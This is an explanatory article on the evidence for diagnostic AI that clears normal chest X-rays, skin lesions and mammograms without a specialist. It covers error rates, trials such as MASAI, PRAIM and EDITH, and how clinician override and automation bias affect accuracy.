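Radiologists reported the X-rays as usual, and the programs' output had no effect on anyone's care. Experts found the 411 errors in staged reviews of the cleared X-rays. The count is a minimum because it leaves out any abnormality the experts overlooked or didn't examine.

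The sensitivity of the Moscow programs is harder to establish than the number of errors. The January 2026 review gives 99.9 per cent sensitivity and 100 per cent specificity because it counts all 260,000 or so flagged X-rays as truly abnormal. The study did count old injuries and age-related changes as "not normal", but programs set to flag anything doubtful would almost certainly still raise some false alarms. The review cites rates of disease on chest X-rays of between 1 and 20 per cent. If 5 per cent of the people in the Moscow study had an important abnormality, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 99 per cent, falling to about 95 per cent if only 1 per cent had one.

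A hospital could try to catch the errors with a second program. Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results*, ran each wrongly cleared X-ray through a different program from the one that had missed it. One program flagged about 130 of the 358 X-rays it was given as abnormal, and another flagged none of its 53. Between them they caught only 74 of the 290 important misses. The researchers estimate that a second program could reduce the savings from clearance by 15 to 20 per cent, because it would also flag more normal X-rays.

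### What counts as normal

Radiologists can agree about everything visible on an X-ray and still disagree about whether it is normal. An old rib fracture, for example, is an abnormality that few doctors would want reported. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024), a program flagged 112 of 458 X-rays that radiologists considered normal. It mistook some nipple shadows for disease. In other cases it may have correctly detected old fractures or long-standing nodules that the radiologists thought too unimportant to mention.

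Researchers define a normal X-ray differently. In the first Danish study, an X-ray was normal only if it showed no abnormal findings, not even chronic changes or unusual anatomy. In the second, an "unremarkable" X-ray could show some minor findings that the researchers had listed in advance. At a sensitivity of about 99 per cent, the program in the first study cleared 28 per cent of normal X-rays and the one in the second cleared 47 per cent. The definitions may account for only part of the difference, since the X-rays also differed, but readers need to know how each study defined normal to compare the two percentages.

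The Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues illustrates how much the definition of "normal" can matter. At the cautious threshold, 60 of the 314 X-rays the program cleared were abnormal, so 81 per cent of its "normal" results were correct. Excluding the 45 X-rays with clinically irrelevant findings raises the figure to 94 per cent, and excluding another 11 with relevant but non-urgent findings raises it to 98 per cent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise any of these figures. Even the "urgent" category was uncertain, since CT scans showed that one of the four urgent findings, a small nodule, was a lymph node.

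Nash and colleagues want the profession or a regulator to agree on a definition of "normal" before hospitals let software clear X-rays, and they want manufacturers to disclose which definition they used. A single definition will still fit some patients badly. The same X-ray may be normal for an old man with chronic lung disease and alarming in a woman of 25. After an operation, the surgeon needs to know whether the changes on the X-ray are expected.

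An agreed definition wouldn't settle the case of the smoker who is coughing and losing weight, either. A chest X-ray is a flat picture in which the heart, ribs and diaphragm can hide a tumour, so even a correct report of "normal" doesn't rule out cancer. The remaining risk depends on how likely cancer was before the X-ray. Suppose X-rays reveal three-quarters of lung cancers and one in ten patients like him has the disease. About one in 37 of those with a normal result still has cancer. Among people at a routine check-up, of whom perhaps one in a thousand has lung cancer, the figure is about one in 4,000. The GP should order a CT scan for the smoker whether a program or a radiologist reported the X-ray as normal.

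The Moscow errors support this. Of the 188 patients whose lung patches the programs missed, 161 had symptoms of a respiratory infection and abnormal breath sounds. One was a 28-year-old man with a fever and a productive cough, whose doctor had heard crackles on the right side, where the X-ray showed a large shadow. In 14 other cases, earlier scans or X-rays had revealed the missed nodule. Bazhin and colleagues found that the records of 198 of the 290 patients contained information that might have changed the reading if the programs had been able to use it. They recommend sending people with symptoms for a diagnostic X-ray outside the clearance scheme.

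That recommendation is a problem for the British proposal, because Nash and colleagues want to use clearance to reduce the backlog of ordinary X-rays, many of which GPs and hospital doctors request for patients with symptoms. The Moscow error rate comes from preventive examinations and may not hold for someone with a cough. In the January 2026 review, the algorithms had an average sensitivity of about 96 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent in studies of hospital patients, well below the figures for the general population.

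### DERM and the urgent skin-cancer clinic

Britain's signature rule covers X-rays, because they use ionising radiation, but not photographs of skin, and some NHS patients are already sent home on the basis of a program's decision. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other skin lesions in adults whom a GP has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. A member of staff photographs the lesion through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it as a type of cancer, a precancerous condition or something harmless.

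Hospitals that use DERM can require a dermatologist to check the lesions it classifies as harmless and sign off on the discharge before anyone tells the patient. Alternatively, they can discharge those patients without a dermatologist's review, as Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has done. Patients stay on the pathway to a dermatologist if their result is suspicious or their lesion is unsuitable for the program, such as a dark streak under a nail.

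In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, provisionally allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years, until 2028, while hospitals and the company gather more evidence. It restricted a rival program, Moleanalyzer pro, to research. Among other things, NICE wanted more evidence on people with black or brown skin.

Researchers who reviewed the evidence for NICE estimated DERM's sensitivity to any skin cancer at about 96 per cent and its specificity at about 65 per cent. In a group of 1,000 lesions that included 100 cancers, it would clear about 585 harmless lesions and four cancers. More than 99 per cent of the people it cleared would be rightly reassured, but one in 25 of those with cancer would go home untreated. The harm to them would depend largely on the type of cancer. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common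 type, grows slowly and rarely spreads, but a melanoma can become fatal while the patient believes it is harmless.

The British Association of Dermatologists has urged caution about using such software without a specialist. Dermatologists point out that a doctor who meets the patient can examine the rest of the skin and sometimes finds a cancer the GP hadn't noticed, while DERM analyses only the photographed lesion. This is a strong objection to replacing a clinic visit. It is weaker where a dermatologist would otherwise review the same photographs remotely, as many NHS hospitals already arrange, because that dermatologist can't see the rest of the skin either.

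Critics also object that much of the evidence comes from the company's own studies. Doctors seldom take a biopsy from a lesion that looks harmless, so a missed cancer may be found only if the patient returns. To measure its real miss rate, a hospital has to check later cancer records for the patients it discharged.

### Would a specialist have caught it?

In the first Danish study, radiologists missed far more disease in their original reports than ChestLink did. But a sign-off duty adds a radiologist's check to the program's, so the duty's value depends on how many of ChestLink's ten misses a radiologist would have caught. At their usual rate of 72 per cent, radiologists would have caught about seven. The true number is probably lower, since an abnormality faint enough for the program to miss may also be hard for a person to see.

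Reading 130 X-rays to find up to seven abnormal ones would be a good use of a radiologist's morning, even if several of the findings were trivial. In Moscow, radiologists would have to read 315,491 cleared X-rays to find at most the 290 important misses identified so far. Sign-off is therefore easier to defend for hospital patients, many of whom are ill, than in mass check-ups.

These programs are highly sensitive partly because they flag X-rays readily, which also produces false alarms. In one sample in the review by Vasilev and colleagues, a program flagged 98 per cent of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 38 per cent of normal ones. For radiologists, the figures were 48 and 96 per cent. Radiologists can also be better at identifying particular diseases. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (2023) describes a comparison of radiologists with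 four commercial programs, all of which mistook a long-standing change at the edge of a 72-year-old man's lung for fluid. Such mistakes are a good reason for a person to read every X-ray that a program flags, but they provide little evidence about the ones it clears.

Dermatologists' results are harder to compare with DERM's. A 2018 Cochrane review estimated that doctors examining patients in person with a dermatoscope would detect 92 per cent of melanomas at a specificity of 80 per cent. The estimate for DERM covers all skin cancers and comes from different patients. A dermatologist would probably also miss some cancers, but not necessarily the same ones.

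Researchers still know little about how much an algorithm's misses harm patients. None of the 21 studies in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* measured patient outcomes. The Moscow patients with crackles in their lungs might have received antibiotics regardless of the X-ray report, because a doctor had already examined them. A person with a small tumour and no symptoms would not have had that protection.

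## Replacing one or both human readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides better evidence about missed disease than chest X-rays or skin checks, because women return every few years and cancer registries record what is diagnosed in between. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Readers overlooked some of these cancers on the earlier mammogram, while others grew too late to be visible on it. If a new way of reading causes more misses, interval cancers should rise, although counting them takes years.

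### Two readers in Europe, one in the United States

In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram independently, while American clinics usually rely on one. The European programmes differ in how they settle disagreements. In Germany a conference of radiologists decides. Britain uses *arbitration*, in which a third expert or a panel reviews the images and decides whether to recall the woman. The programme in Córdoba, in southern Spain, has no such step and recalls a woman if either reader wants to, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*.

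A second human reader finds cancers that the first misses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* compared the readings of 257,671 Danish mammograms with the breast cancers found within two years. Sensitivity was 63.7 per cent for the first reader alone and 73.9 per cent with both readers and arbitration, at almost the same specificity. The second reading doubles the workload, and Vara estimates that about 97 per cent of mammograms are normal.

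A European programme can replace one of its two readers with an algorithm and still have a radiologist look at every mammogram, but an American clinic has only one reader, so replacing that reader would mean no radiologist looks at the mammograms.

### From aid to sole reader

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews how screening programmes have tried to fit software into this work. The table orders the main designs by how much the software decides on its own.

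| Design | What the program does | Radiologists who read a low-risk mammogram | Compatible with a sign-off duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Marks suspicious areas or warns the reader | Two in Europe, one in the US | Yes |
| Triage | Reads first and decides whether one or two radiologists follow | One | Yes |
| Second reader | Takes the place of one of the two radiologists | One | Yes |
| Sole reader of low-risk mammograms | Reports them as normal | None | No |

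When a program replaces the second reader, how the service settles disagreements matters a great deal. Researchers in Munich simulated a service that held no conference and recalled a woman whenever either the program or the one remaining radiologist flagged her. The recall rate rose from 13.4 to 25.5 per cent, but the number of cancers found stayed the same.

Some designs let the program both clear the lowest-scoring women and recall the highest-scoring ones without a radiologist's agreement. In a simulation on 114,421 Danish mammograms, a program did both and left the middle group to two radiologists. This arrangement would have found 6.81 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.91 under ordinary double reading, and recalled fewer women.

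Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens and found that services using software detected about as many cancers as those without it. Using the software for triage cut initial readings by 44 to 70 per cent. Replacing the second reader saved less work than it seemed to, because disagreements with the program could send cases to arbitration. But 11 of the 13 studies used old mammograms. If only the program flagged a woman, she hadn't been recalled at the time, so researchers often can't tell whether the program was right, as they could in a trial where clinicians acted on its output.

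### MASAI and the second reader

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to triage by a program called Transpara or to ordinary double reading. In the triage group, Transpara scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and saw the program's marks only on the 8s and 9s. Two radiologists read the 10s, with the marks visible. Radiologists were to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

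*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about nine in ten mammograms went to a single reader. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports 109,692 readings under double reading and 61,248 under AI triage, a fall of 44 per cent. That is roughly 2.1 readings per woman under double reading and 1.2 under triage.

MASAI's interim analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the program and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference was not statistically significant and that the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not fallen. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the full trial's more conclusive result as 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000, with no significant increase in false alarms.

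The interval cancer results were published later, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the triage group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, or about 82 women against 93. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether interval cancers rose by more than a margin fixed in advance, and they did not.

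Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with the program and 73.8 per cent without, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a deadly one. Radiologists found about 74 more cancers at screening in the triage group, but only about 11 fewer women in that group had an interval cancer. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screen or would never have harmed the woman.

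Some signs suggest that the extra detection was useful. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as evidence of real benefit. The medical reference service epocrates adds that the triage group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types. The next screening round should be a better test, because cancers that radiologists found early in the triage group should not appear in that group's later results.

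MASAI is good evidence that most women don't need a second radiologist when a program has scored their mammogram as low-risk. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show that the first is unnecessary too. Gommers has said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Even a country with a strict duty of human sign-off could adopt the Swedish design.

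Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested a program as second reader on 55,581 women's mammograms. One radiologist and the program together found 4.70 cancers per 1,000, compared with 4.50 for two radiologists, and recalled slightly fewer women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Danish screening adopted software, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 and the radiologists' workload fell by a third. The Danish comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the service could account for part of the improvement.

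### PRAIM and the problem of choice

The German screening study, PRAIM, is much larger than MASAI but harder to interpret because it was not randomised. Eisemann and colleagues compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used Vara's software to read the mammograms with 201,079 women for whom neither radiologist used it. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram.

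The radiologists' choice of software distorted the comparison. Some saw in the worklist which mammograms the program had tagged as normal, read those in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore got more than its share of easy mammograms. The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to mammograms that could plausibly have been in either group, based on who was reading and what the program had predicted.

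| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubles the gain in cancers found. It also turns a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, presumably because radiologists who recall many women used the software more often. Adjusting for such differences is reasonable, and several other methods produced similar results. The researchers also checked whether their method would show an effect where none existed. The difference was only 0.8 per cent, but the margin of error ran from about −10 to +12 per cent, so the check can't exclude a sizeable bias. The company funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

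More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, only some of which would ever spread. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Radiologists using the software found fewer of the highest-grade invasive cancers, 0.6 against 0.8 per 1,000, though this is one of many comparisons in the study and may not mean much. The published results don't include interval cancers, which will help to show how much the extra detection was worth.

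Much of the software's contribution came from what Vara calls a safety net. A radiologist reads the mammogram unaided, and if she judges it normal but the program rates it highly suspicious, a warning prompts her to look again. This happened 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of the women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

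### The British trial

Britain will test two of these designs on a larger scale. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the registry entry for a trial called EDITH, plans for 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. NHS England, in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, puts the number at nearly 700,000. The trial randomises clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone who attends a centre on the same day gets the same kind of reading:

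- On ordinary days, two human readers look at each mammogram.
- On "second reader" days, one person reads first and the program reads afterwards.
- On triage days, the program reads first. One person then reads the mammograms it rates as low-risk, and two people read the others.

Human arbitrators review disagreements about recall and, on triage days, any mammogram with a very high score. Women can opt out, and two human readers review any images the program can't process, for example because of breast implants.

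Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, and the other sites should open over the following months. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had reported that the trial would start in April and compare five programs, but the researchers now say they have tested four. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, told LBC that the trial could free up radiologists' time but "won't be a quick fix" for the radiologist shortage (*NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*).

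EDITH's researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, the difference found in MASAI's interim results, and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also measure how much work moves to arbitration, which could settle whether using a program as the second reader saves time. British women are screened only every three years, so the interval-cancer results will probably not arrive before the early 2030s. The results won't show whether a program can safely be the sole reader, because a person will read every mammogram.

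### Mammograms without a radiologist

AITIC, in Córdoba, is the prospective trial that comes closest to answering that question. It used the same program as MASAI on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Under the plan in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, mammograms scoring 7 or below would count as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists would read the rest with the program's help.

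Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the results:

| | Double reading | Program clears low-risk mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Change in radiologists' workload | – | −63.6% |

These percentages imply about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls. Córdoba's rule that either reader can recall a woman may have contributed to the extra recalls, since arbitration could have prevented some of them. The gains came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. In tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles, detection and recall hardly changed.

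In AITIC, radiologists left nearly two-thirds of mammograms unread, yet more cancers were found than when radiologists worked without the program. They had no chance of finding cancer in the low-risk group, but the program helped them with the rest, where most of the cancers were. The published totals don't show how many more cancers a service would find if its radiologists had the program's help and also read every mammogram.

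The women in AITIC also had human readers. The registry entry describes one group of women whose mammograms all had double reading both with and without the software, so the ordinary reading could still catch a cancer in a mammogram that the program had cleared. This was a sensible way to protect the women, but it means that AITIC tested autonomous clearance as a method of reading without yet running it as a service.

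PRAIM makes it possible to estimate what the human readers contribute. Across both groups, the program tagged 262,055 mammograms as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them, about one in 5,800. The rate was higher, about one in 4,300, where neither radiologist reported with the software. The "normal" tag may have made radiologists who used the software less careful, but the way radiologists sorted their mammograms could also explain the difference, and the number of cancers is small.

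Reading these mammograms did harm as well as good. Radiologists recalled 3,067 of the women whom the program had tagged as normal and found cancer in 45, so about 3,000 women without cancer had further tests. Some of the 168 biopsies in this group were also unnecessary. A woman who is recalled but does not have cancer can spend an anxious week or two waiting to hear that she is well. People who argue for a human reader usually leave out this harm and count only the cancers the reader would find.

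Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI group. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without software, compared with the 17.6 per cent they reported, and the recall rate would have been 15 per cent lower. Again, most of the gain comes from the safety net, not from leaving mammograms unread. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as before. They might read better with fewer images, or they might recall more women if every image they saw was one the software hadn't tagged as normal.

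Other estimates are also encouraging but indirect. ScreenTrustCAD's researchers estimated that their program alone would have found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women, against 4.50 for two radiologists, but both radiologists had read the same mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. Letting a program clear examinations could have removed about 70 per cent of human readings and missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. None of these studies can measure what happens to a woman with cancer when the program clears her images and nobody calls her back.

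Elías-Cabot and her colleagues, who ran AITIC, warn in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* that a service that leaves many mammograms unread would also need automatic checks on image quality and continuous monitoring of the program. Without a radiologist reading each mammogram, the service needs another way to notice poor images.

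*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google program that did well on 115,973 old NHS mammograms. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. Without monitoring, a program clearing mammograms at the wrong threshold could miss many cancers before the interval cancers revealed the problem.

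### What Vara's certificate allows

In September 2026, Vara announced Europe's first certificate for software that clears mammograms on its own. According to MedTech Dive, the certificate puts the software in class IIb, the same medium-to-high-risk class as ChestLink. A radiologist must still read every mammogram the software doesn't clear, so it can't recall a woman by itself.

The certificate allows Vara to sell its software for this use, but it doesn't oblige any screening programme to accept it. Germany's binding guideline still requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. Vara writes that screening services won't start using the software immediately and aren't meant to. It expects the certificate to allow more trials and to give guideline writers a product to consider. Vara says the certification rested on its monitoring system, which it presents as its answer to European rules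 on human oversight.

That claim is more modest than the announcement might suggest, and it fits the evidence. PRAIM studied Vara's software while radiologists still read every mammogram. A programme that adopted autonomous clearance now would be the first to find out the resulting interval-cancer rate, so it ought to introduce the change as a trial.

### The New York dispute

Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, went much further than Vara when he said that software could replace many of the hospitals' radiologists if the rules allowed it. Semafor reports that he also expected major cost savings. Katz believes software is already better than people at spotting breast cancer, while Mohammed Suhail, the San Diego radiologist, warns that AI reading alone would kill patients. The trials offer a way to test both claims.

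Some evidence supports Katz's comparison with human beings, at least if he meant one radiologist working alone. On the old NHS mammograms, Google's program had a sensitivity of 54.1 per cent and the first reader 43.7 per cent, though the program also raised slightly more false alarms. Both figures are low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. But *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that programs beat radiologists in experiments where both read a selected set of images, and do only about as well as the original readers on ordinary screening mammograms. In a country with single reading, that may be enough to make Katz's proposal worth testing.

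The case for replacing radiologists is weaker than the case that the programs are accurate. MASAI saved 44 per cent of the reading work, almost entirely by dropping second readers, whom American clinics don't generally have. To save a comparable amount, Katz's hospitals would have to leave some mammograms unread by a radiologist, which MASAI did not do. There is little American evidence for doing that. Sossavi and colleagues include a simulation on 26,540 mammograms from one academic centre, in which a program cleared the lowest-scoring images and a radiologist read the others. This approach would have found 6.48 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.52, a difference of about one cancer in total, and recalled fewer women. Because the study was retrospective and covered only one hospital, it justifies running a trial but not changing a city's service.

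If Suhail's warning covers mammograms, he is right that some women would be harmed. PRAIM suggests that radiologists would find a cancer in roughly one of every several thousand women whose mammograms a program clears, and delay would harm some of those women. But radiologists also miss cancers. In the Danish study, the first reader alone missed more than a third of them. Suhail would need to show that the program's misses do more harm than the radiologists' misses and false alarms combined, and the trials of screening mammograms so far give little sign of that. Those trials did not cover CT scans of injured patients in emergency departments, where a miss could kill within hours and his warning is more plausible.

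Software might help American women more by assisting their radiologists than by replacing them. In a large Korean study, AI-STREAM, single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with a program's help and 5.01 without it, and recall did not change significantly. Using software this way would save Katz little or no money. If he wants evidence for the cheaper option, his hospitals could run autonomous clearance alongside their ordinary readings, as Córdoba did. Radiologists would still read every mammogram, so the trial would not need the rule change he is waiting for.

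## Whether clinician override corrects errors or adds them

Katz and Suhail disagree about whether software or radiologists read mammograms better, but a service that uses both must also decide which reading to follow when they conflict. A radiologist who makes the final decision can harm patients by overruling a correct result as well as help them by correcting a mistake, though supporters of human review tend to count only the corrections.

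### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a program reads screening mammograms and a radiologist then reviews every result, with the power to change it in either direction. The program's sensitivity is *s*, so it flags a share *s* of the cancers and misses the remaining 1 − *s*. The radiologist rescues a share *r* of the misses by recalling women whom the program cleared. She also wrongly dismisses a share *w* of the program's correct alarms. Sensitivity after her review is:

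*s* + *r*(1 − *s*) − *ws*

Review therefore raises sensitivity only if *r*(1 − *s*) is greater than *ws*.

If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, a program with a sensitivity of 90 per cent flags 54 of them and misses six. If the radiologist then catches 20 per cent of the misses but dismisses 5 per cent of the correct alarms, she adds 1.2 detections and loses 2.7, and sensitivity falls to 87.5 per cent. She is four times as likely to correct any given miss as to dismiss any given correct alarm, but the correct alarms outnumber the misses by nine to one, so to raise sensitivity she would have to be more than nine times as likely. With a program that finds 99 per cent of cancers, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

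The same arithmetic supports human review when the program is poor. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only a third of the cases, missing two for every one it caught. Clinicians reviewing every patient would therefore have raised sensitivity as long as *r* was more than about half of *w*, which almost any competent doctor could manage.

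A reviewer can also spare healthy women a recall. Suppose the program wrongly flags 497 (5 per cent) of the 9,940 women without cancer. The radiologist dismisses 60 per cent of these false alarms, but she also recalls 1 per cent of the healthy women the program cleared. The table shows the results if she may change any decision, only escalate (recall women the program cleared) or only dismiss (clear women it flagged). All the rates are illustrative.

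| | Program alone | May change anything | May only escalate | May only dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 60 | 54 | 52.5 | 55.2 | 51.3 |
| Healthy women recalled | 497 | 293 | 591 | 199 |
| Mammograms she reads | 0 | 10,000 | 9,449 | 551 |

A radiologist who may change anything spares 204 healthy women a recall and loses 1.5 cancers, or one cancer for every 136 women spared. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good exchange. The condition for sensitivity can't settle it, because it leaves out false alarms and counts every cancer equally. Plesner observed that one chest X-ray program's mistakes were more serious, on average, than radiologists' mistakes. If the same were true here, the 1.2 cancers the radiologist rescues could matter more than the 2.7 the radiologist loses.

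A radiologist who is only allowed to escalate cases can't lower sensitivity, however good the program is, because she can't dismiss a case it has flagged (*w* is zero). But she has to read 9,449 mammograms to find 1.2 more cancers, and she also recalls 94 more healthy women.

The last column describes autonomous clearance, which saves radiologists the most reading. They can no longer catch a cancer the program misses, but they can still wrongly dismiss one it flags. A service that adopts autonomous clearance should therefore examine the alarms its radiologists dismiss as closely as the mammograms its program clears. The MASAI and EDITH trials, for example, already limit dismissals of the highest-scoring mammograms.

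### Why independent mistakes matter

A radiologist who finds 75 per cent of cancers on her own will usually catch a smaller share of the cancers a program misses, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. She would catch 75 per cent of them only if her errors were independent of the program's, meaning that the cancers it missed were no harder for her than any others. Two programs can also miss mostly the same abnormalities. In Moscow, a second program caught only about a quarter of the important abnormalities that the first had missed. The programs missed so few abnormalities overall that, if their errors had been independent, the second would probably have caught nearly all of those the first missed.

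Independence alone isn't enough, either. Suppose this radiologist's mistakes really are independent of the program's and she always follows her own opinion. She catches 4.5 of the six cancers the program misses but dismisses 13.5 of the 54 it correctly flags, which leaves 45 of the 60 cancers detected. That is 75 per cent, the same as she would have found without the program, and the program's sensitivity makes no difference because she always follows her own opinion. If she always deferred to the program instead, her review would add nothing. To do better than either alone, she needs some way to tell when the program is wrong, so that she can override it then and defer to it otherwise.

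A service could avoid that problem by recalling every woman whom either of them flags. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 1.5 of the 60 cancers. But their false alarms would also add up, and the rule may not catch the extra cancers, as the Munich simulation of it showed.

If a radiologist sees a program's answer before forming her own, her mistakes start to resemble the program's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without a program's prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the program missed was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the prompts. The researchers deliberately included many examinations on which the program was wrong, so the drop may be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

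Those two percentages are estimates of *r*. If a program finds 90 per cent of cancers, a reader who catches 71 per cent of the cancers it misses can dismiss up to 7.9 per cent of its correct alarms before her review lowers sensitivity. A reader who catches 39 per cent can dismiss only up to 4.3 per cent.

Services can protect a reader's independence by having her record an opinion before she sees the program's result. The safety net in the German screening study worked in roughly this order. Its warning appeared only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, so it could only prompt her to escalate. But this approach requires a person to read every mammogram without help first, so the service loses much of the time that software could save.

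### Accepting a wrong answer

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the program was fake. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

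| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group, who according to RSNA had practised for more than 15 years on average, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones and doesn't show how radiologists did without any, so part of each gap comes from right suggestions helping them. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of programs in clinical use, and nobody's care depended on the answers.

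In a later experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants recorded their own interpretations of X-ray examinations before seeing a program's verdict and a map of the areas it was based on. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. These drops were much smaller than the gaps in the mammography experiment. Committing to an answer first may have protected the participants, but the experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, and here the researchers measured the change from unaided performance.

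On these figures, the feedback would have helped on balance if it was right more than about a quarter of the time. A reader with automation bias, who follows the program too readily, catches fewer of the cancers it misses but also dismisses fewer of the cancers it correctly flags.

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably stop its errors from worsening their reasoning. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. The researchers put clinically significant errors into some of the suggestions for one group, and those doctors reasoned significantly less well. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

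People also follow bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second radiologist who can see the first one's opinion may therefore also be a weak check, which is a good reason for screening programmes to keep their two readings independent.

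### Rejecting a right one

Doctors can also ignore good advice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust and overrule a program even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies have reportedly found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Experience helped the senior radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but it may also lead experts to resist correct ones.

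Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, measured how well readers identify cancer when they have help from a program that is better at it than they are. They gave 61 readers from 17 countries MRI scans from 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant prostate cancer. Each reader assessed 60 scans twice, once with the program and once without, four weeks apart. The program marked suspicious areas and gave each man a score from 1 to 10.

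The main result was the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen man with significant cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen man without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect reader would score 1. The program raised the readers' score from 0.882 to 0.916, but it scored 0.947 on its own.

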